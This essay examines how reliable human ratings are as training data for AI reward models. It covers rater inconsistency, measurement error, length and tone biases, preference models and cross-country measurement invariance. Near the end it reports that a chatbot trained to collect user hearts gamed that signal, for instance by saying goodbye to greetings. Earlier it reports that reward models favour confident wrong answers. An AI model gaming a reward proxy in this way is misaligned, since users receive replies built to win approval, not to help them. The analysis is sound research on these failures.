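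*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test of whether people repeat their ratings. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same answer in 68 percent of the pairs. The rate was 74 percent where they had first called that answer "much better" and 59 percent where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few people this difference could be due to chance.

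Very different ways of choosing could produce that 68 percent. Leaving ties aside, suppose people have a favorite in every pair and choose it with probability 0.8 each time. Two choices then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68. A reward model that correctly identified every favorite would still predict only 80 percent of single choices. But people who held firm views on 36 percent of the pairs and chose at random on the rest would also repeat their choice 68 percent of the time. Their choices on the other 64 percent of pairs would carry no information, whereas every choice in the first case carries some.

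### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues built a taxonomy of ratings around this distinction, which they borrowed from survey research. In that field, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that many people gave more or less random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Each of the taxonomy's four types comes with a check.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Check |
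|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No view; the person answers because the task requires it | Repeat the identical item later and see whether the score holds |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the item without changing its meaning |
| Measurement artifact | A fault in the measuring, such as a confusing form or a rater who did not read | Swap the order of the responses; look for high scores on obvious failures |
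| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not yet a firm one | See whether the score survives the other checks and fits the person's scores on related items |

Ghafouri and colleagues would discard the first type, collect the second more carefully, fix the form or screen the raters for the third, and train on the fourth. Stability checks can't detect a rater who consistently interprets "helpful" in an unusual way. Comparisons between groups are meant to address that problem.

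Ghafouri and colleagues applied the scheme to two datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful requests to a chatbot are, from 0 to 100. They looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 percent) were inconsistent.

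Ghafouri and colleagues hand-sorted 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once, and the scores differed by at least 15 points. In one case, the rater said "Hello", the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and the rater scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged 25 of the cases to be non-attitudes, including an accurate explanation of geocaching that one person scored 89 and 15. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, such as a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a rater could see as balanced (87) or evasive (54). They classed four as artifacts, including one in which the chatbot had only repeated the user's question and the rater scored it 47 one time and 1 the other. They took the last case, a political remark scored 63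 and 85, to be a real but unsettled view.

### How far to trust the counts

Both headline percentages include differences that may have been reasonable. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 involved identical replies. In the other 71, the rater scored two different replies, and one may have been better than the other. The percentage also depends heavily on which pairs count as candidates. It is about 55 percent in an appendix that uses a much wider pool.

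The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It comes from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request more harmful than the other in four of them. Their detailed coding implies that in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings, the rater scored the more harmful request well above the milder one, as a careful rater should.

The three pairs with equivalent wording are better evidence. In these pairs, 29 percent of raters' scores differed by more than 15 points and 17 percent by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to much the same request in different words. The rate of large differences was 24 percent for the reactor pair but only 5 percent for a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. So wording changes some scores a lot, at least on technical and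 alarming subjects, though three pairs are too few to establish how common this is.

The 44 hand-sorted cases are useful illustrations, but they can't provide a rate either, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and do not say how many identical repeats were consistent. They also find it telling that all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and the like were classified as non-attitudes. But they classified cases partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a view about the content, so this result was almost guaranteed. Four of their published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, which might mean that the rater skipped the item rather than changed her mind.

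Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result is that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and defined inconsistency as how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, relative to the same rater's scores on random sets of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, and across raters inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with the average harm score.

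But requests on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one rater gives every request about drugs a 90, while another gives 20 to a question about safe doses and 95 to a request for a synthesis recipe. The second rater would look less consistent and more lenient, but may just have read more closely. The simulation behind the changed verdicts also drew only five raters per request. Verdicts changed for 17 requests when all five raters came from the more consistent half, but also for 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Some of these changes would occur with any small sample, and without a comparison with randomly chosen halves, we can't tell how many.

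All the evidence on changed verdicts concerns harm, and the PluriHarms raters scored requests rather than an assistant's replies. Judgments of helpfulness, such as which answer better explains a spreadsheet formula, may well be more stable. No one trained a model on the filtered data, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve one.

They answer two common objections. The first is that errors average out over many raters. They reply that the errors lean towards lenience, but this reply rests on the theme measure, so it is weaker than it looks. The second is that a better statistical model could absorb the errors. They reply that a missing preference needs different treatment from a weak one. This is sound, because no statistical model can recover a view that the rater never had.

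The other objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with content and wording. The gap between the reactor and Goldman Sachs pairs supports their response, although scores for the harmless questions were so close to zero that they had little room to vary. Better evidence would be cheap to collect, since they estimate that repeating 5 percent of the items in a $5,000 rating task would add $250.

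### What unreliable scores do to a correlation

Reliability has a numerical definition, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between the things scored. It runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). Unreliable measures make real relationships look weaker than they are, and the attenuation formula says by how much:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

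Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors are uncorrelated with each other, so they increase the standard deviations without adding to the covariance.

Suppose the stable part of users' ratings correlates at 0.6 with how well users fare later. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire about later welfare has a reliability of 0.8, measurement error lowers the observed correlation to 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.38. An analyst who ignored this error would conclude that ratings account for 14 percent of the variation in welfare, instead of 36 percent. A weak correlation between ratings and outcomes is therefore poor evidence against ratings unless the reliability of both has been measured.

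Averaging makes ratings more reliable. If four people rate each response and their errors are independent, the reliability of the average rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the observed correlation rises to 0.48. With enough raters, pooled judgments become very repeatable. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare different ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses, then repeatedly split the judgments into random halves and recalculated the preferences in each. The reliability was 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled and 0.966 when they weren't. This result is compatible with individuals changing their minds about a third of the time, and it is the best support for the view that noise averages out. However, splitting the data can't reveal a bias that raters share, because both halves would contain it.

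Raters can also be consistent over time and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay, every repeated score was within one point of the original. Yet agreement between raters on overall similarity was only 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Judging similarity is a different task from judging helpfulness, but if the pattern carries over, adding raters will produce a precise average of differing opinions, and raters will agree more about a response's form than its meaning.

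Reward models also perform less well on questions where people can reasonably disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) had three annotators estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response in 150 pairs. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 for questions with a single correct answer and at 0.57 for questions with several acceptable answers.

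### Length, format and confident tone

Researchers can look for stable signals besides helpfulness in ratings by comparing the responses people chose with the ones they rejected. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly the choices in a dataset favor a trait, and a positive score means raters preferred it. The three datasets here are PRISM, votes from the public Arena site, and MultiPref, which combines votes from experts and non-experts.

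| Trait of the response | MultiPref | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| More concise | −0.29 | −0.09 | −0.23 |
| More bold and italic text | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| More polite | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

Raters favored longer responses in MultiPref, PRISM and Arena. Bold text mattered in MultiPref but hardly at all in PRISM, so a preference for formatting is evidently not a fixed feature of human judgment. Arena voters were indifferent to politeness. These findings are only associations, and longer responses may have won because they contained more content.

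That approach requires choosing the traits in advance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead used sparse autoencoders, networks that break text into a limited set of recurring features, to find what distinguished the responses. A few readable features accounted for most of what could be predicted about people's choices in seven datasets. They also distinguish the preferences people express from those a dataset can measure. If the two responses in every pair are equally accurate, collecting more choices won't show whether raters care about accuracy.

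*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models by varying the length of correct answers while keeping their substance fixed. Each school mathematics problem had three answers: a wrong one, a correct one of about the same length (roughly 170 words), and a padded version of the correct one that averaged 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often with or without padding. The oldest model barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones at equal lengths, but strongly favored the correct answers when they were padded. Several newer models penalized padding so heavily that they sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

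The developers of the newer models had curated their training data to remove the preference for longer responses, and apparently overcorrected. So a reward model's bias can come from engineers' attempts to fix a bias as well as from the people who supplied the ratings.

The result for confident tone was more uniform. Fein and colleagues added a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the start of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6 percent on average.

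Fein and colleagues reduced the biases for length and against hedging by finding the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to each bias and subtracting it. Accuracy on a standard benchmark fell little or not at all. The same technique did not work for the preference for agreeing with the user, which researchers have examined more directly in experiments with users.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small language model with a penalty for length, subtracting 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The responses got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly, though its multiple-choice scores held steady. Confidence and accuracy didn't change when the model was trained without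 the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing such biases, and none came with enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

Ratings contain more than style. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined an older reward model before and after training on 160,800 human choices that Anthropic had collected. Before training, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one, other things being equal. Afterwards, it scored 2.09 points higher. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training on the human choices had moved the model towards what its developers wanted, though it still rewarded eloquence.

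After training, the reward model still differed from the human choice in 26 percent of pairs. A separate language model labeled the same data and matched the human choice in only 34 percent of the pairs where the reward model had differed from it both before and after training. Some of those human labels were probably mistakes or close calls. But the two models might also make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove the humans wrong.

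### Do people judge results or decisions?

So far the question has been which features of a response affect its rating. When an assistant works through a task in many steps, there is also the question of what raters are judging. The usual assumption is that each step earns some reward and that people tend to prefer the stretch of behavior with the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested an alternative based on regret, which is how far a stretch of behavior falls short of the best decisions available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a stretch is

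regret = value of the starting position − (reward collected + value of the final position)

where the value of a position is the most reward that one could still collect from there.

Suppose a delivery van is ten steps from a destination worth 50 points and each step costs 1 point, so its position is worth 40. If it drives two steps towards the destination, it collects −2 and its new position is worth 42, so its regret is 40 − (−2 + 42), or 0. If it drives two steps away, it also collects −2, but its new position is worth 38, so its regret is 4. The model based on total reward rates these two stretches equally. The regret model predicts that people will choose the first about 98 percent of the time, which seems much closer to what anyone would do.

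Knox and colleagues taught people a game of this kind, with coins to collect and sheep to avoid, and then asked them to choose between short clips of the van's movements. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They scored each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the choices. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, the total-reward model 0.62 and the regret model 0.57. The total-reward and regret models assigned people's actual choices a geometric mean probability of 54 and 57 percent respectively, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The regret model predicts better, but neither model predicts individual choices well.

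The difference matters more for training than those figures suggest. Under the total-reward model, adding the same amount to the reward for every step doesn't change the predicted choices between clips of equal length. A reward model fitted that way could therefore give the van 1 point per step instead of deducting 1, and the van would then get the most reward by never arriving. Under the regret model, the two versions predict different choices, so they can be distinguished using the data.

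This was a game with known rewards, so applying the result to assistants takes some care. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that most language model training treats each response as a single step, where the two preference models are nearly equivalent. They expect the difference to matter for longer tasks. For example, a rater comparing two half-finished attempts to repair a program might prefer the one that has passed fewer tests so far, because it has found the real fault. Training that interprets this choice as a preference for the larger total reward so far will infer the wrong rewards.

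Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that they could change the standard people judged by. Training people to judge by total reward or by regret moved their choices closer to that standard, and in some settings so did rewording the question. If a company asks raters which attempt is "better" without saying whether it means the results so far or the quality of the decisions, each rater has to decide which of the two to judge.

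## Group comparisons: does a rating mean the same thing in every population?

Raters who have to decide for themselves what "better" means won't all decide alike. If they differed at random, averaging over many of them would still give something usable. But if raters in different countries tend towards different meanings, the average, and the assistant trained on it, will depend on how many raters the company hired in each country. Psychologists have a standard way to test for measurement invariance, the property that would rule this out.

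### Intercepts and loadings

The usual model treats a score as a straight line:

x = τ + λη

Here x is the score and η (eta) is the amount of the construct, such as how much a response helped. The intercept τ (tau) is the score people give when η is zero. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the score rises for each unit of η. Real scores also contain random error, which the examples below leave out.

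If two groups have different intercepts, one group rates everything higher. Suppose users in one country rate an ordinary response 70 and users in another rate it 50, although it helps them equally. A company runs two equally good models in these countries. Model A has 80 percent of its users in the first country, and model B has 20 percent. A's average rating is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50, or 66, while B's is 54. The 12-point gap comes entirely from where the users live, but the company might well retire B because of it.

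Differences in loadings are harder to notice, and ordinary habits of answering surveys can produce them. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which East Asian respondents used the middle of rating scales more than North Americans did. It also cites work in which Chinese respondents gave less extreme rejections than British ones, but the two groups did not differ at the approving end. For example, one group might score a bad response 10 and an excellent one 90, while a second group, which avoids the bottom of the scale, scores them 50 and 90. If the first group has an intercept of 0 and a loading of 1, the second has an intercept of 45 and a loading of 0.5, so its scores show only half the difference between the two responses.

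Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to match between groups | What researchers can then compare | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions belong to which construct | Only the general structure | One group treats accuracy and warmth as separate qualities, the other as a single one |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Differences between scores, such as the gain from one response to another | One group avoids low scores |
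| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores | One group is more generous throughout |

### How the tests work, and what they miss

The tests need several questions about the same construct. With a single thumbs-up, a low average in one country could mean that the assistant helped less there or that people there are harder to please, and we can't tell which from the clicks alone.

In multi-group factor analysis, researchers fit the model to all the groups at once and add constraints in steps. They first require only that the same questions belong to the same construct, then that the loadings are equal, then that the intercepts are equal too. Each step usually worsens the fit slightly, and a large drop suggests that at least one question works differently in at least one group. A common measure of fit is the comparative fit index (CFI), where 1 is a very good fit and a drop of more than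 0.010 counts as a failure. *Trust in artificial intelligence and AI-assisted social and civic decision-making* applied this rule to a survey of young people in Egypt, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates. The CFI was 0.983 at the first step, 0.984 at the second and 0.982 at the third, which supported comparing average trust across the three countries.

Another method is to test each question separately for differential item functioning. Researchers match people from two groups on their overall score and check whether they still answer the question differently. Suppose French and Brazilian users who give a response the same total score differ in how they rate "it was friendly". If the gap is the same at every total score, the question has different intercepts in the two countries. If the gap widens as the total rises, the question has different loadings.

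Both methods compare the questions with one another, so they can miss a bias that all the questions share. If one group avoids low scores about equally on every question, no question stands out and the model still fits. The pattern then appears in the results as a difference in the construct, as though that group had really seen less difference between good and bad responses.

To detect this, researchers need something whose size they know independently of the questionnaire, which could be an error planted in a response. If a false figure harms users in two countries equally but lowers ratings by 20 points in one and 10 in the other, ratings in the second country are half as sensitive to that error.

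### When the less useful response scores higher

Unequal loadings can lead training to favor the wrong response. Suppose the loading is 1 in group 1 and 0.5 in group 2, and the intercept is zero in both. Response P helps only group 1, by 1 unit, and response Q helps only group 2, by 1.5 units.

| Response | Benefit to group 1 | Benefit to group 2 | Total benefit | Score from group 1 | Score from group 2 | Total score |
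|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Q does half as much good again as P, but P has the higher total score, so an assistant trained on the total would learn to give P. Group 2 loses out only because its members use the scale more cautiously. (The example assumes that benefits to different people can be added together, which some economists and philosophers dispute. A company that averages its users' ratings treats them in much the same way.)

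Asking people to choose between P and Q would remove the intercepts, because each person's intercept appears in both scores:

(τ + λη_P) − (τ + λη_Q) = λ(η_P − η_Q)

Pairwise comparisons treat generous and harsh raters alike, which is an advantage over star ratings and sliders. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) likewise acknowledge in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that their slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are.

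But the loading still affects whether P or Q wins overall. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, group 1 picks P about 73 percent of the time and group 2 picks Q about 68 percent of the time. If each group makes the same number of choices, P wins 53 percent overall. If group 2 had a loading of 1, it would pick Q 82 percent of the time, and P would win 46 percent overall.

Stretching each group's scores to the same spread would not solve the problem here. It would produce a tie, because it would also hide the fact that group 2 had more to gain.

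Choices alone also can't show which group has the lower loading. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that estimate both how good a response is (its reward) and how much judgments of it vary (its spread). They proved that multiplying every reward and spread by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. Group 2's mild preference for Q could therefore reflect a small benefit, a low loading or erratic judgments. Fang and colleagues fix the scale with extra labels that record whether each response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. These labels would help compare groups only if both groups set the bars in the same place, which raises the same question as whether their ratings mean the same thing.

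*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) adds response time as a clue to how strongly a person prefers one answer. Response time would also need checking between groups, since people read at different speeds, particularly in a second language.

Pairwise comparison also can't correct for groups judging different qualities. If group 1 judges how informative a response is and group 2 judges how comforting it is, subtracting one response's rating from another's gives a difference in informativeness for group 1 and a difference in comfort for group 2. Rescaling can't make these the same quantity.

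### Differences in preference data

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, who talked with 21 models in late 2023. The models' ranking varied by region. Compared with their overall ranks, PaLM 2 was four places lower among participants in the United States, Llama 7B was seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B was seven places higher in Africa.

These shifts are hard to interpret because rankings based on random samples of 100 people also varied a good deal, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. Some may also reflect what people talked about, since participants chose their own topics and at least one model did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones.

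Disagreement within a single country is clearer. When the most popular model in the American sample appeared beside three others, it was people's first choice at most 45 percent of the time. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 Americans choose one model for everybody. When all 100 were white, the population as a whole appeared to do better than with a representative group, but non-white participants did worse.

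In PRISM, participants rated responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good, which suited the aim of recording personal opinions. But when two participants disagree, their scores can't show whether they had different preferences or were judging different qualities of the response.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose among four responses, some of which leaned one way on either of two dimensions, traditional versus secular values and security versus self-expression. In every country, many people leaned each way on both dimensions, so nationality only roughly predicts what someone will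 prefer. The survey may somewhat exaggerate this spread, because it placed each person using only about seven choices per dimension, and someone with no leaning could easily land off center by chance.

Two groups can look more alike than they are if raters never see the responses on which the groups would disagree. In the same survey, Zhang, Milli and colleagues had 21 language models answer the same requests. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four responses sampled in the usual way included one with traditional values. Prompting the models to write four responses with diverse values raised the figure to 60 percent.

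Users in different regions also want different things from assistants. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Claude interviewed 80,508 of its users and sorted their answers. Learning was the main wish of 14 percent of participants in Central Asia, compared with 8 percent worldwide. Personal transformation, a category that includes emotional support and companionship, was the main wish of 19 percent in East Asia, compared with 14 percent worldwide. The participants were volunteers, and they weren't rating responses. Still, someone who mainly wants a tutor could reasonably understand "helpful" differently from someone who mainly wants a companion.

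### Formal tests on ratings of AI systems

No one appears to have published a formal invariance test of helpfulness ratings for AI assistants. The closest studies concern empathy, trust and people's confidence in using AI.

Schmidmaier and colleagues tested whether ratings of a system's empathy work the same way in English and Chinese. They compared 200 people who answered in English, most of them living in Europe, with 200 in mainland China. Each participant watched one of four videos of a system in use. Two of the systems expressed empathy, and the other two were plain applications. Participants then answered ten questions on a slider from 0 to 100, including whether "the system understood my needs".

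The scale passed at all three levels. The CFI was 0.974 at the first level, 0.971 with equal loadings and 0.964 with equal intercepts. A second fit index was slightly outside its recommended range at every level. The two groups rated the empathic systems similarly, but the Chinese participants rated the plain applications much higher, with medians up to 52 points apart on the questions about emotional responsiveness.

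Taken at face value, the pass means that the Chinese participants really did perceive more empathy in the plain applications. However, a reluctance to give low scores on any of the ten questions could produce both the pass and the gap. Schmidmaier and colleagues list this as one explanation, and add that different companies recruited the two groups and that the two cultures may interpret a lack of empathy differently. Fifty-two points seems a lot for reluctance alone to explain, but the study can't determine whether it does because it didn't measure how participants use scales. Whatever the cause, an assistant trained on these scores would be rewarded much less for becoming more empathic if its raters were Chinese.

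A trust scale was less comparable between populations. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, asked 1,426 people in China and the United States 22 questions about trust in generative AI. The loadings matched across the two countries, but some intercepts did not, and the researchers had to let those differ. People with the same underlying trust would therefore answer some questions differently depending on their country.

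A scale can also pass a fit test while failing seriously in one group. *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale* compares 700 people who knew little about AI with 176 who knew more. Requiring equal loadings lowered the CFI by 0.009, just within the limit. Yet loadings were notably lower in the less knowledgeable group, and some were negative, meaning that people with more confidence in using AI scored lower on those questions. If a question about helpfulness had a negative loading among novices, training on their answers would make the assistant less helpful.

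Comparisons between men and women have had better results. The trust scale, the Turkish scale and a five-question scale of attitudes to mental health chatbots (*Development and Validation of the Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Scale*) all passed, and the last also passed across age groups. On this limited evidence, country and expertise are more likely than gender to change what a score means.

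### Wellbeing scales across countries and languages

Researchers comparing users' later wellbeing across countries need to make the same checks, which can be hard to run. *A cross-sectional study examining the reliability and invariance of the Depression, Anxiety, and Stress Scale–21* covers ten countries and regions and seven language versions. More than half of the respondents were from mainland China, and the statistical model for all ten groups together failed to reach a solution. The researchers instead drew 15 percent of the Chinese respondents at random and tested that smaller group alongside the other nine, repeating the draw five times. A company whose users are concentrated in a few countries might have the same problem.

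Scores on the same scale can be comparable across very different countries. *The Water Insecurity Experiences (WISE) Scales are suitable for use in high-income settings* used data from 4,928 people in the United States, Australia, Bangladesh, Brazil and Uganda, and its results supported scalar invariance. The scale measures a specific hardship, and questions about experiences with water probably leave less room for interpretation than questions about whether life is going well or whether a reply was helpful.

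How much invariance a wellbeing study needs depends on its design. If researchers randomly assign people within one country to two versions of an assistant, both groups should have the same intercept, which then drops out of the comparison as it does with pairs of responses. If they run the experiment in both Brazil and France and ask whether the effect was larger in Brazil, only the loading has to match across the two countries. A survey that compares average wellbeing among Brazilian and French users needs equal intercepts as well.

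### Different values or different readings?

When two groups disagree about a response, they may want different things or may be interpreting the rating question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these two causes call for different remedies.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues give an example of the first. A user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. They all understand the rater's question, so rewording it wouldn't make them agree. A single reward model would have to favor one group or reward vague replies that suit neither. Training for both makes more sense, either by adapting to each user or by fitting separate models.

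Developers have begun to do this by country. *PALMs* (2026) trains one model for each of the five countries in the dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues later collected, using training sets ranging from 92,348 pairs of responses for France to 192,696 for India. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) fits country-specific reward models to PRISM data from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

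The tenant's question about her notice period illustrates the second kind of disagreement. One reply tells her to check her lease, and another warmly assures her that thirty days is enough. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative picks the first, and a rater who takes it to mean supportive picks the second. Yet both might agree that the first reply is safer advice and the second is kinder. If the supportive reading is common in one country and the company mistakes it for a difference in values, it will train a model for that country that gives warm but wrong answers, which the raters there did not want. The company can avoid this by asking raters separately which reply gives better advice and which is more considerate.

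A company could also make the opposite mistake by treating the disagreement over faith as a misunderstanding and writing more and more detailed guidelines until its raters agreed. Their agreement would show only that they had followed the guidelines, and the data would no longer reflect one group's wishes.

If raters stop disagreeing when asked more specific questions, they had probably read the original question differently, and if they still disagree, they probably differ in what they value. Interviews about how people understood a question would also help distinguish these cases, and the study of water insecurity used them alongside its statistical tests. Zhang, Milli and colleagues collected written reasons for 44 percent of the comparisons in their dataset. Researchers could search these reasons for signs that raters were applying different criteria.

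Checks against outside evidence are useful too. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* compares each country's reward model with opinion survey answers from people in that country. A close match would suggest that the model had learned something about their views, not just how they interpreted the rating task.

The distinction isn't always sharp. Someone can understand both meanings and still believe that comfort is part of being helpful. Asking about accuracy and comfort separately would yield a judgment of each, but people would still have a values disagreement about how much weight each deserves.

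### How much invariance is enough?

Many researchers would call full invariance too strict a requirement, and they often accept partial invariance, in which most questions work the same way in every group and the rest have their own intercepts or loadings in each. Sun, Liu and colleagues took this approach with their trust scale. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) uses a related technique called alignment, which identifies the groups in which each question works differently. Researchers can then judge whether the exceptions are few enough to ignore.

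Training can tolerate some differences between groups as well. If P helps both groups more than Q does, P gets the higher total score for any positive loadings. Unequal loadings can reverse the result only if P is better for one group, Q is better for the other, and the loadings differ enough. In the worked example, Q would get the higher total score if group 2's loading were above two thirds. The problem may be small for many everyday requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet formula, because people in different countries probably agree on what a good answer looks like.

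This argument is weaker for the signals companies can collect most easily. Partial invariance depends on having several questions, so that those that work the same way in each country can compensate for those that don't. A thumbs-up is a single question, so if its loading differs between countries, the company has no others to use. Even with several questions, the ones that behave alike may share a bias. To begin testing, a company could add four or five specific questions, and an occasional planted error, to paid rating tasks in each country where it has many users.

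## Training experiments: what models learn from different measures

In a training experiment, researchers change the reward signal, keep the rest of the training the same and compare the resulting models. Any difference between the models then comes from the signal or from chance. Researchers can't tell whether users end up better off unless they measure that too, and few have.

### Hearts and goodbyes

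Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can leave a heart on a reply, and about one reply in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the chatbot to get more hearts. They chose hearts partly because they correlated with return visits. New users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-ups was associated with 5 percent higher odds.

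Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85 percent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

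They combined it with two other reward models, one for helpfulness, trained on expert annotators' comparisons, and one for safety. Each reward model scored only replies to its own prompts: instructions and reasoning problems for helpfulness, attempts to provoke harmful replies for safety, and everyday messages from users for hearts. The chatbot wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the one that the relevant reward model scored highest. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from where it started. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, and only the weight on hearts varied.

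Han and colleagues then ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
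| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent with the moderate version and 28 percent with the aggressive one. The researchers calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 19 percent for the moderate version. This is probably too narrow, because it treats every prompt as independent even though one user can leave many hearts. The evidence for a gain from the aggressive version is much stronger, with an interval of 19 to 37 percent.

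Han and colleagues report losses of helpfulness of 4 and 16 percent. Those percentages don't mean much, because a score from this kind of reward model has no zero point. The Bradley-Terry formula is a better guide to the size of the loss. By that formula, annotators should prefer a reply that scores 0.25 lower than its rival about 44 percent of the time, and one that scores 0.07 lower about 48 percent of the time. The aggressive version was therefore somewhat less helpful by the annotators' standard, and the moderate one only slightly less.

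The chatbot's tone became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive version sometimes answered "ok" or gibberish with a goodbye, turn after turn. The researchers saw no such repetition from the moderate version, but it said "bye" nearly three times as often as before, and in one example it answered a greeting with a farewell.

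People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. A good conversation leads to both a warm goodbye and a heart, so the two are correlated even if the goodbye does nothing for the user. Training then led the model to say goodbye even without a good conversation. The separate sets of prompts probably made this easier, because the helpfulness model did not score replies to everyday messages. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high.

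The reported A/B test results include hearts but not return visits, so it remains untested whether a chatbot trained to collect hearts brings users back.

### Longer conversations and return visits

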